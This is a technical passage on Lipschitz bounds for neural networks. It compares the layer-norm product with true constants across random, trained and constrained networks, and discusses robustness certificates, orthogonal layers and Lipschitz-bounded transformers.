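| 6 | 1.984 | 2,049 | 66.0 | 49.2 | 7 | 1.984 |

The product roughly quadruples with each layer, although the function hardly changes. The network computes the tent as 1 − max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 1 − 2x). As in Network B, the two ReLUs are never active at the same input, but the product bound counts both.

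The bounds also depend on how the weights represent the function. We can write the same tent as max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2). With six hidden layers, the true constant between 0 and 1 stays at 1.984, but the ℓ∞ product rises to 131,136. K₄ is no longer exact in this form and grows linearly with depth. For a similar network that approximates the product xy of two inputs between −1 and 1, all the bounds Pintore and Després computed, including K₄, grow exponentially, although xy has an ℓ∞ constant of only 2 on that square.

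### What theory predicts for random networks

Hand-built networks could be unusually bad cases. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) derived how the true constant grows in a typical random network. The networks have d inputs, L hidden layers of N units each, and one output. The weights are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/N), or 1 in the output layer. This is a variant of He initialisation, a standard way to choose starting weights. Each weight matrix roughly doubles the squared length of a vector and the ReLUs remove about half of the result, so lengths stay the same on average.

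Without biases, and with high probability, the Lipschitz constant is within a fixed factor of

- √d · √ln(eL) for inputs in ℓp with p below 2,
- d^(1−1/p) · √ln(eL) for inputs in ℓp with p of 2 or more.

It therefore grows like √d in ℓ1 and ℓ2 and like d in ℓ∞. The depth term √ln(eL) rises only from 1 for one hidden layer to 2.4 for a hundred. The width N doesn't appear.

The theorem requires N to be at least some constant times dL⁶ln(eL). If that constant is 1, a network with ten inputs and ten hidden layers needs about 33 million units per layer. Practical networks may not resemble the limit that the theorem describes.

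Adding biases to a ReLU network cannot lower its Lipschitz constant. If we multiply an input by t and divide the output by t, the biases' contribution shrinks to zero as t grows, so the network behaves like its bias-free version far from the origin. Dirksen and colleagues also prove an upper bound for biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution, such as a normal one. In ℓ2, this bound is a constant times √d(√L + √ln N), which still grows slowly with depth.

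The theory also implies that random sampling can greatly underestimate the ℓ1 constant. The gradient at a random input resembles a vector of d standard normal numbers, whose largest entry is between 3 and 4 when d = 784. But the ℓ1 constant is of order √784 = 28, because at some inputs the gradient is concentrated in a single coordinate. A few random samples are unlikely to include such inputs.

### The product at the same initialisation

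We can estimate the ℓ2 product for these networks from the norms of large random matrices. When N is much larger than d, the first layer has a spectral norm of about √2, each of the L − 1 square matrices about 2√2, and the output layer about √N. The product is therefore about 2^(3L/2 − 1)√N.

The product of the matrices without the activations has norm about 2^(L/2)√d, because no activation halves the squared length after each layer. The next table compares how the three quantities grow. The theory determines the true constant only up to a factor.

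| Hidden layers | True constant, in units of √d | Linear network, in units of √d | Product, in units of √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 91 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 32 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1,024 | 540 million |

Each additional hidden layer makes the product about 2.83 times looser, because a square random matrix stretches vectors by up to 2√2, but the signal almost never points in the direction that is stretched most. Width adds a factor of √(N/d), because the output layer is most sensitive to one direction in an N-dimensional space, and changes in the d inputs reach only a small part of that space.

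Even the tighter bounds, θ, SeqLip, LipSDP and the global version of ECLipsE, cannot go below ϑ, so they cannot go below the linear network's norm. In these networks, all of these bounds grow exponentially with depth, while the true constant barely grows. Some choice of biases would raise the true constant to ϑ, but ordinary random biases leave it far below.

In ℓ∞, the product also gets looser as width grows. The absolute values in a row of a hidden weight matrix sum to about 1.13√N, or 36 for N = 1,024 units, while the spectral norm is 2.83. For inputs in ℓ∞, multiplying the ℓ2 product by √d therefore usually gives a tighter bound than using the ℓ∞ norm at every hidden layer.

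### Measurements on deep random networks

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* compares 13 methods on random ReLU networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs. Each weight matrix has a spectral norm drawn at random between 0.8 and 2.5. For hidden layers of 40 units, the global ℓ2 bounds are:

| Layers | Product | θ | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.3 | 9.01 | 8.69 | 4.94 | 3.77 |
| 10 | 81.7 | 11.0 | 8.76 | 3.56 | 1.95 |
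| 15 | 1,209 | 56.8 | 33.5 | 9.17 | 3.91 |
| 20 | 5,187 | – | 50.8 | 10.6 | 3.19 |
| 25 | 24,404 | – | 75.1 | 8.98 | 2.11 |

The product is at least 6 times too large for 5 layers and at least 11,500 times too large for 25. All the entries are upper bounds, so the true factors may be much greater. Width has little effect here, partly because the experiment uses the same range of spectral norms for all widths. With 20 layers, the product is about 1,600 to 2,500 times the LipSDP bound at every width from 10 to 60.

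For the 25-layer network, LipSDP took 98 seconds, ECLipsE 29 seconds and ECLipsE-Fast 0.035 seconds. The exact version of SeqLip took under 3 seconds for networks with 10 units per layer, but didn't finish within 10 minutes for 20 units. Calculating θ took 93 seconds for 15 layers and almost an hour for 20, which was over the time limit. The time roughly doubled with each added layer, which suggests that the program added up every term separately. Combettes and Pesquet's recursion needs only 210 matrix norms for 20 layers, so calculating θ should be feasible at this size.

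The paper also tests networks of up to 70 layers with ELU activations. For 70 layers of 100 units, the product is 9.5 × 10¹⁴. ECLipsE-Fast reduces this to 3.3 × 10⁷ in 0.38 seconds, and ECLipsE to 97,000 in about 9 minutes. LipSDP was too slow to run on the whole network. Running it on blocks of 10 layers and multiplying the results gave 37,000 in 14 minutes on three processors.

On a ball of radius 1, the most accurate version of the 2025 method gave a bound of 11,000 for the same network in 16 minutes. For the 30-layer network of the same width, it gave 0.0000017, compared with ECLipsE's global bound of 1.37. These local bounds may be invalid if the program uses the paper's incorrect slope formula for ELU.

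A test with leaky ReLU networks avoids this problem and includes a lower bound. The networks have 128 units per layer and spectral norms between 2 and 2.5. The upper bound in the table holds for a ball of radius 5, and the lower bound is the gradient norm at the ball's centre.

| Layers | Product | Upper bound | Lower bound | Product is too large by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 | 12.2 | 0.235 | 5.5 to 285 |
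| 30 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 0.0015 | 17,000 to 2 × 10¹³ |
| 60 | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0000063 | 2.6 × 10⁷ to 7 × 10²⁶ |

The range for deep networks is very wide. It closes when the ball shrinks to a radius of 1/3125, because the upper bound then falls to the gradient norm for all three networks. On that ball, the product for 30 layers is 2 × 10¹³ times the true constant.

For the larger ball, the random-matrix estimate suggests that the true constant is nearer the lower bound. It predicts that the product grows 2.83 times faster per layer than a typical gradient, and the measured factor between 30 and 60 layers is also 2.83. However, a typical layer in these networks shrinks changes in its input by about a fifth, so the deep networks compute almost constant functions. A useful classifier cannot be almost constant, so factors such as 10¹³ shouldn't be carried over to trained networks.

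### Trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux compared the product with estimates of the true constant for trained networks. They trained networks with 20 ReLUs per layer on 15,000 points from a random smooth function of two variables. With only two inputs, a grid search over the gradient finds nearly the true constant. They also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and searched for large gradients with simulated annealing, a randomised search method. The last column divides the product by the best lower bound.

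| Network | Layers | Product | SeqLip | Best lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| Two inputs | 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 |
| Two inputs | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| Two inputs | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |
| MNIST | 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 7 |
| MNIST | 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 36 |
| MNIST | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 278 |
| MNIST | 10 | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 | about 42,000 |

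For the two-input networks, the ratios are close to the actual overestimates. SeqLip removes only part of the error, and its estimate at 10 layers is still 144 times the grid-search value.

The MNIST ratios are less certain because annealing can miss the steepest gradient. On the 10-layer network with two inputs, it found 5.77 where the grid search found 17.1. If annealing also found only a third of the true constant for the 10-layer MNIST network, the product would still be about 14,000 times too large. The SeqLip values for MNIST come from the greedy version, so they are only estimates.

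For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux report a product of 3.62 × 10⁷ and a greedy SeqLip value of 5.45 × 10⁶. Their result differs from that of Szegedy and colleagues because they used different weights. The paper gives no lower bound for AlexNet, so it doesn't establish whether the product is close to the true constant. It also takes the constant of max pooling to be 1, which is too small for AlexNet's overlapping windows. If their program made the same assumption, a valid product would be eight times larger, about 2.9 × 10⁸.

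Pintore and Després tested smaller MNIST networks, with two convolutions and two dense layers, in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. In ℓ1, the products for their three designs are 2,172, 8,916 and 13,480, and K₄ is between 9 and 11 times smaller. In ℓ∞, K₄ appears to be up to 17 times smaller than the product, but much of this gain comes from how they treat max pooling. They set a pooling layer's constant to the number of pixels in its window, although its ℓ∞ constant is 1. For a network with two 2 × 2 pooling layers, correcting this would divide the product by 16, and K₄ would lose its advantage. Neither comparison includes a lower bound on the true constant.

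### Changes during training

Training changes every layer a little at each step, and these changes compound in the product. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) models this with stochastic differential equations, which describe how a quantity evolves under random influences. The equations track the norm of each layer and the logarithm of the product of these norms, which is the sum of their logarithms. For brevity, the paper calls this product the Lipschitz constant, although it is an upper bound on the true constant.

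The product can change during training even if the function does not. In Network A, for example, moving the factor 3 from the second output weight to the first layer lowers the ℓ2 product from 9.487 to 4.243 without changing the output. A rising or falling product therefore does not show that a network has become more or less sensitive. To show that, we would need upper and lower bounds on the true constant at several stages of training.

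The choice of training method affects both the product and its looseness. Pintore and Després trained their largest MNIST network with three strengths of a penalty on the squared weights:

| Penalty | Product in ℓ1 | K₄ in ℓ1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,480 | 1,216 | 11.1 |
| 0.001 | 4,436 | 422 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 774 | 123 | 6.3 |

The smaller penalty cut both bounds by about two thirds, and test accuracy stayed between 97% and 98%. The larger penalty reduced the product 17-fold, but accuracy across the tested designs fell to between 95% and 97%. Part of the reduction in the product came from its moving closer to K₄. This is consistent with the argument in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) that the product is loose for unconstrained weights but that architecture and training can tighten it.

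### Depth matters most

In all of these experiments, the product becomes looser with depth at similar rates. In Scaman and Virmaux's tests, the ratio of the product to the best lower bound grows by a factor of about 2.5 per layer for two-input networks and 4.3 for MNIST networks. The factor is 2.83 for wide random networks and approaches 4 for the networks that compute x². The product may be within a factor of ten of the true constant for a shallow network, but for plain chains of ten or more layers it is usually thousands of times too large, or more.

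The evidence for an effect of width is weaker. Theory gives an extra factor of √(N/d) at initialisation, but the experiments with random networks hold the layer norms fixed, and Scaman and Virmaux's two-input networks all have 20 units per layer. Most of the networks with good lower bounds also have very few inputs, because searching for the steepest gradient gets harder as the number of inputs grows.

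None of these test networks has residual connections. Residual blocks with small branches have bounds close to 1, so the error per block may be much smaller than in a plain chain. The rates measured here therefore can't be extrapolated to a residual network with 50 layers or to a transformer.

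## Robustness certificates and networks with constrained layers

A classifier scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. A change to the input can alter the prediction only if it closes the gap between the highest score and another. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast that gap can shrink as the input moves, which gives a certified radius within which the prediction cannot change.

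Let L be an ℓ2 bound for the whole vector of scores. Suppose a change δ in the input lowers the highest score by a and raises another score by b. The gap between them shrinks by a + b, and

a + b ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 L‖δ‖₂.

In ℓ2, the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ is below gap/(√2 L), where gap is the difference between the top two scores. In ℓ∞, each of these scores can change by as much as L‖δ‖∞, so the certified radius is gap/(2L). In ℓ1, the two changes add up to at most L‖δ‖₁, so the radius is gap/L. *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the general radius for ℓp, gap/(2^(1−1/p) L).

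In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) state a different condition for ℓ∞, which requires the gap to exceed Lε/2 for robustness at radius ε. This required gap is too small by a factor of four. For example, if a single input x has scores x and −x, then L is 1. At x = 0.3 the gap is 0.6, so the condition would certify a radius of 1, but moving x by only 0.4, to −0.1, changes the prediction.

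### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has two classes, where the score of class 1 is the output of Network A and the score of class 2 is always 6. At the input (0, 0) the scores are 0 and 6, so the classifier predicts class 2 with a gap of 6. The nearest inputs where the scores tie lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2.

| | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual distance to a tie | 1.414 | 1 |
| Radius from the true constant (4.243 and 6) | 1 | 0.5 |
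| Radius from the product bound (9.487 and 12) | 0.447 | 0.25 |

The radius is inversely proportional to L, so a bound that is 2.24 times too large makes the radius 2.24 times too small. The effect is severe in deep unconstrained networks. The product bound for Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer MNIST network is 4.5 million, so a gap of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.0000016.

Even with the true constant, the radius in the example is smaller than the actual distance, because the general formula allows both scores to change and here only one does. We can avoid this gap by bounding the difference between the two scores directly. The difference 6 − f(x) has ℓ2 constant 3√2, so the radius is 6/(3√2) = √2 ≈ 1.414, which equals the actual distance. With more than two classes, we compute such a radius for each rival class and take the smallest. If the last layer is affine and its weight matrix has rows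 w₁, w₂, …, the bound for classes i and j is ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ times the bound for the earlier layers. This is never worse than the general formula, since ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last layer.

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The share of inputs that are classified correctly and are actually robust at that distance may be higher.

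A robustness certificate depends as much on the gap as on the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* compares two classifiers on one small photograph. A standard network, ResNet-56, has a gap of 10.2, but a change of ℓ2 length 0.07 is enough to close it. A 1-Lipschitz network has a gap of only 0.34, corresponding to a certified radius of 0.24.

### Keeping every layer's norm at 1

If no layer has a Lipschitz constant above 1, the product bound for the whole network is at most 1. Most certifiable networks use this design, and they differ in how they keep the weight matrices within the limit during training. The table shows what each method guarantees in exact arithmetic.

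| Method | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² | nothing | norm 1, orthogonality |
| Spectral normalisation by power iteration | nothing | norm 1, with errors upwards |
| Spectral normalisation by an upper bound | norm at most 1 | norm equal to 1 |
| Björck iteration, stopped early | norm at most 1, if it was at most 2 | orthogonality |
| Cayley transform, block reflections | orthogonality | – |
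| Matrix exponential, series cut short | nothing | norm 1, orthogonality |
| Row-sum rescaling (AOL) | norm at most 1 | orthogonality |

Spectral normalisation divides the weight matrix W by an estimate of its spectral norm, computed by power iteration. Power iteration underestimates this norm, so the normalised matrix can have a norm slightly above 1. This hardly matters during training, but a certificate requires a final upper bound on the norm, for example from Gram iteration.

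Spectral normalisation controls only the largest singular value. The earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 and √5. Normalisation changes these to 1 and 1/3, so a change along the weaker direction shrinks to a third of its length. Stacking many such layers can make the network far less sensitive than its Lipschitz bound allows, which makes large gaps hard to reach.

An orthogonal matrix has only singular values of 1 and preserves every length. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so multiplying the norms of such layers loses nothing, and any looseness in the bound comes from the activations. (A matrix that isn't square can preserve all lengths only if it has at least as many outputs as inputs. Otherwise it discards some directions and preserves lengths in the rest.)

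Björck iteration makes a matrix orthogonal by repeatedly replacing W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each round changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Starting from σ = 1/3, successive rounds give 0.481, 0.666, 0.852, 0.969 and 0.9985. For any σ between 0 and 2, the result lies between −1 and 1, so if the starting norm is at most 2, one round is enough to make it at most 1. Stopping early therefore leaves the matrix only approximately orthogonal, but the certificate remains valid. Anil and colleagues use two or three rounds per training step and 15 or more at the end.

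*Lipschitz Thinking* shows that in the penalty method, a gradient step on the penalty with suitable constants is exactly one round of Björck iteration. But the training loss also moves the weights away from orthogonality at every step, so the final matrix is only close to orthogonal.

The Cayley transform starts from a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A and computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is orthogonal. For A = [[0, ½], [−½, 0]] the result is [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], a rotation. Training can change the entries of A above the diagonal freely. Luo and colleagues note that the transform never produces an orthogonal matrix with eigenvalue −1, such as a rotation by 180 degrees. A block reflection I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ reverses every direction in the column space of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged.

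The exponential of A, I + A + A²/2 + …, is also orthogonal, but a truncated series generally isn't. With A = [[0, −t], [t, 0]], the first three terms stretch every vector by a factor of √(1 + t⁴/4). This factor exceeds 1 by 12% for t = 1 and by less than two parts in ten million for t = 0.035.

AOL, short for "almost-orthogonal Lipschitz", needs no iteration. It divides column i of W by √dᵢ, where dᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of M = WᵀW. The rescaled matrix has norm at most 1. Since 2|xᵢxⱼ| ≤ xᵢ² + xⱼ², we have ‖Wx‖² = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ ≤ Σᵢ dᵢxᵢ², and dividing each column i by √dᵢ turns the right-hand side into ‖x‖².

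### Convolutions

Normalising the reshaped kernel doesn't guarantee that a convolution is 1-Lipschitz, because the layer's norm can be up to three times that of the reshaped kernel when the kernel is 3 × 3. AOL extends directly to convolutions, because its rescaling factors can be computed by summing the absolute values of the kernel convolved with its own mirror image. The rescaled layer has norm at most 1 for any image size.

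A convolution with circular padding acts on each Fourier frequency through a small matrix. Applying the Cayley transform or a block reflection to each of these matrices makes the whole layer exactly orthogonal. However, the resulting kernel is usually as large as the image, so the network must compute a Fourier transform and its inverse at every layer, even after training. For zero padding, we can surround the image with zeros, apply the orthogonal layer and crop the result. This keeps the norm at most 1 but no longer preserves lengths.

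SOC, another method, applies the exponential series to the kernel itself. It recomputes the terms for each input, so making it more accurate also makes predictions slower.

The network in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses no convolutions. It multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some channels by one pixel up, down, left or right, and then multiplies by the matrix's transpose. Shifts with circular padding only rearrange numbers, so they preserve lengths. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, falls from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network can no longer combine information from neighbouring pixels.

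They justify the design with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem fails for very small images. For example, on a circle of three pixels, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves lengths. The theorem holds if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high for a k × k kernel, and the one-dimensional case shows why. If a kernel has more than one nonzero weight, let a and b be the first and last. Take two images that each have one pixel equal to 1 and the rest 0, with those pixels exactly as far apart as a and b. These images are perpendicular, so a convolution that preserves lengths would keep them perpendicular. But their outputs overlap at just one pixel and have dot product ab, which is not zero, so the convolution does not preserve lengths.

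LipNeXt's training algorithm keeps the network's matrices orthogonal. It multiplies each matrix by the exponential of a small update, approximated by a truncated series, and restores exact orthogonality with a singular value decomposition after every pass through the data. The network trains in bfloat16, a number format with rounding errors of up to 0.4%, so *Lipschitz Thinking* cautions that whether the network's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

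### What constrained ReLU networks cannot compute

Both layers of Network B have ℓ2 norm √2. If we divide each by √2 to bring the norms down to 1, the network computes |x|/2. Its true Lipschitz constant is then 1/2, half the upper bound of 1 given by the product of the layer norms.

No other choice of weights lets a network with one hidden ReLU layer represent |x| under this norm constraint. If hidden unit i has input weight wᵢ and output weight uᵢ, it changes the slope of the function by |uᵢwᵢ| at its kink. These changes add up to at most ‖u‖‖w‖, which is at most 1, whereas the slope of |x| jumps by 2, from −1 to 1. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions Using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2023) proves this limit for all ℓp norms.

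Adding layers doesn't let a ReLU network represent |x| either if every layer has ℓ2 norm at most 1. **Such a network can have a gradient of length 1 on only one of its affine pieces**, and |x| needs one piece with slope 1 and another with slope −1. When the gradient is computed backwards from the output, no weight matrix can lengthen it, and a ReLU that is off sets its coordinate to zero. On a piece where the final length is 1, every hidden unit with a nonzero coordinate must therefore be on. All such pieces then pass the same vector back from the last hidden layer, and the same argument applies at each earlier layer. So these pieces have the same gradient and the same units on, which makes them a single piece.

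Anil and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for every increasing componentwise activation with constant 1: if the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. Neumayer and colleagues extended the one-piece result for ReLU to all ℓp norms with p above 1. They also showed that, with ℓ∞ limits, the total change in slope along a line is at most 2 for a ReLU network of any depth. With absolute-value activations, n layers can produce a zigzag with 2ⁿ straight pieces, each of slope 1 or −1.

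### Activations that preserve the gradient

Sorting solves the problem because it only rearranges coordinates. The constrained first layer of Network B maps x to (x, −x)/√2. Sorting this pair gives (−|x|, |x|)/√2, and the output weights (−1, 1)/√2 map the result to |x|. Both matrices still have norm 1.

In ℓ2, the absolute value works just as well as sorting as an activation, because sorting a pair is the same as rotating it by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (Ducotterd, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) proves that networks whose layers have ℓ2 norm at most 1 can represent the same functions on any bounded region whether they use absolute values, sorting, or PReLUs with slopes limited to [−1, 1]. ReLU networks under the same constraint can represent only some of these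 functions.

Ducotterd and colleagues learn a separate activation for each neuron. Each activation is piecewise linear, with evenly spaced breakpoints. It is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its values at neighbouring breakpoints differ by no more than the spacing, and their method enforces this limit at every training step. A penalty on changes in slope removes unneeded pieces. In their tests, networks with learned activations clearly outperformed the alternatives in reconstructing images and at least matched them on other tasks. Neumayer and colleagues prove that networks whose activations have three linear pieces can approximate anything that networks with other componentwise 1-Lipschitz activations can, although they may need more layers.

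Neumayer and colleagues leave open the harder question of whether such networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in ℓ2. Anil and colleagues proved that sorting networks can do so for functions with one output, but their proof uses ℓ∞ limits on all layers after the first, and practitioners rarely use these limits.

Residual blocks can overcome the limitations of ReLU in networks with constrained layers. The block x − τWᵀφ(Wx + b) is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 for any activation φ with slopes between 0 and 1, as long as 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖². Between two inputs, the block multiplies the change by I − τWᵀDW, where D is the diagonal matrix of φ's slopes between those inputs. This matrix is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between 1 − τ‖W‖² and 1. They are therefore all between −1 and 1, so the matrix has norm at most 1. With ReLU, W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the block computes x + 2 max(0, −x), which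 is |x|.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that networks of these blocks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded region. A fixed width is enough if norm-limited linear maps are placed between the blocks. Murari and colleagues state that their first result extends to functions with several outputs, such as classifiers, although *Lipschitz Thinking* describes that case as unknown.

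### Does a small constant limit accuracy?

A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself limit accuracy. Dividing all scores by L gives any L-Lipschitz classifier a constant of at most 1 and leaves every prediction unchanged, as Newhouse and colleagues note, citing Béthune and colleagues. The division also shrinks the gaps between scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change the certified radii, which depend on the ratio of gap to constant.

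A 1-Lipschitz function can separate two classes perfectly and robustly if their examples are far enough apart. Suppose every example of class A is at least 2r from every example of class B, and let d_A(x) and d_B(x) be the distances from an input x to the nearest example of each class. The function f(x) = (d_B(x) − d_A(x))/2 is 1-Lipschitz. It is at least r on all examples of A and at most −r on all examples of B, so every example has a certified radius of r. This guarantee covers only the given examples. A network also has to classify new images well, and the function it needs may be hard to learn with constrained layers.

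The training loss strongly affects the result. With two classes, a gap of 0.34 gives the correct class a softmax probability of only 58%, so the usual loss treats a robust prediction as an uncertain one. Practitioners therefore divide the scores by a temperature inside the loss. They also subtract an offset, typically √2 Lε, from the correct class's score, so that this score has to exceed the others by enough to certify the prediction at radius ε. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers ordinary accuracy.

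### Certified accuracy on images

The usual test radii in ℓ2 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A change of length 36/255 could alter one of them by 36 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, or all of them by about 0.65 levels each.

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks, including BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues that uses block reflections, and a 2022 network built from AOL layers. Some of the networks were trained on additional images produced by a generative model. The last three columns give certified accuracy in percent.

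| Network | Generated images | Accuracy | 0.141 | 0.282 | 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

LipNeXt improves ordinary accuracy more than robustness. With generated images, it is 5.5 percentage points ahead of BRONet on unchanged images but only 1.3 points ahead at the largest radius. Without generated images, AOL still has the best result at that radius, but its ordinary accuracy is much lower. More data helps both LipNeXt and BRONet at every radius, with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a finding by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy.

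Certificates in ℓ2 give only weak guarantees against changes that affect every pixel. For an input with 3,072 coordinates, a certified ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 2/255 (108/255 divided by √3,072), while tests of ℓ∞ robustness commonly use 8/255.

ImageNet, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes, is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of two radii and compared them with BRONet and LiResNet, an earlier 1-Lipschitz design:

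| Network | Generated images | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 0.141 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet | yes | 0.141 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | no | 0.141 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet | no | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | no | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Certified accuracy still improves as networks grow, though depth helped less than width. On 400 of the classes, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

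The main competing certificate for large images is randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most frequent class. It is also a Lipschitz certificate. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets a certain class, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For noise with standard deviation s, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1/s-Lipschitz in ℓ2, whatever network is inside. If the two most frequent classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

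(s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With s = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this is 0.64.

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than constrained networks do. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 in 2019, compared with LipNeXt's 41.2% at a radius of only 0.141. Carlini and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% in 2022 by using a generative model to remove the noise before classifying.

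In return, constrained networks certify images much faster and with certainty. They need one run of the network per image, while smoothing has to estimate p₁ and p₂ from thousands or tens of thousands of runs. Because this takes so long, most smoothing studies test at most 1,000 images. The estimate can also be wrong, so smoothing has a small probability, usually kept below 0.1%, of certifying an image that isn't robust.

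### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained language models with a Lipschitz bound that holds throughout training. They rescaled the attention scores, removed layer normalisation, limited the norm of every weight matrix and replaced each residual sum with the weighted mean (1 − 1/N)x + (1/N)g(x), where N is the number of layers. Length again means RMS length, and the length of a sequence is that of its longest token.

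Most of their models use Muon, a training algorithm whose weight updates have a known maximum spectral norm. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and then adds an update of norm at most η, the norm of a matrix can't grow beyond 1/λ, because at that norm the shrinkage removes η, which is the most an update can add. Chen, Li and Liu, in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that Muon with this shrinkage implicitly solves a training problem with a limit on the spectral norm.

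The training algorithm greatly affects the Lipschitz bound. Two small image classifiers both reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the one trained with Muon and a limit on the singular values had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with the more common AdamW had a bound of 7,618.8. The Muon-trained classifier also kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

A small transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss of 1.29 was better than the 1.47 of a published baseline, although that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Results were much worse for models with 145 million weights, trained on text from the internet:

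| Limit on each matrix norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (baseline) | – | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ also needed four times as much training text as the baseline.

When all the matrix norms are at most 1, tokens never exceed an RMS length of 1, and the weighted means keep the bound from growing with depth. But with norms of 16, a block with two matrices can multiply lengths by up to 256. For N = 12, the weighted mean reduces this factor to (11 + 256)/12 ≈ 22 per block, so after ten blocks the bound on the tokens' length is about 3 × 10¹³. The bound on attention contains the length of the values times the length of the queries or keys, so it grows with the square of the tokens' length, to around 10²⁷ for a single block. Multiplying such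 factors over all the blocks soon gives a number with hundreds of digits.

The bound is still valid, since every step uses a correct inequality. But it allows for inputs that drive every block to its limit at once, and real text is far from doing this. The largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, though sampling can't prove that the true constant is small.

A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful robustness certificate. Suppose the model scores 50,000 possible next tokens and the top two scores differ by 10. A change of RMS length ρ in the scores has an ℓ2 length of √50,000 · ρ, so the certified radius is 10/(√2 · √50,000 · 10²⁶⁴), or about 3 × 10⁻²⁶⁶, which is about 10²⁴⁹ times smaller than the rounding error of a double-precision number near 1.

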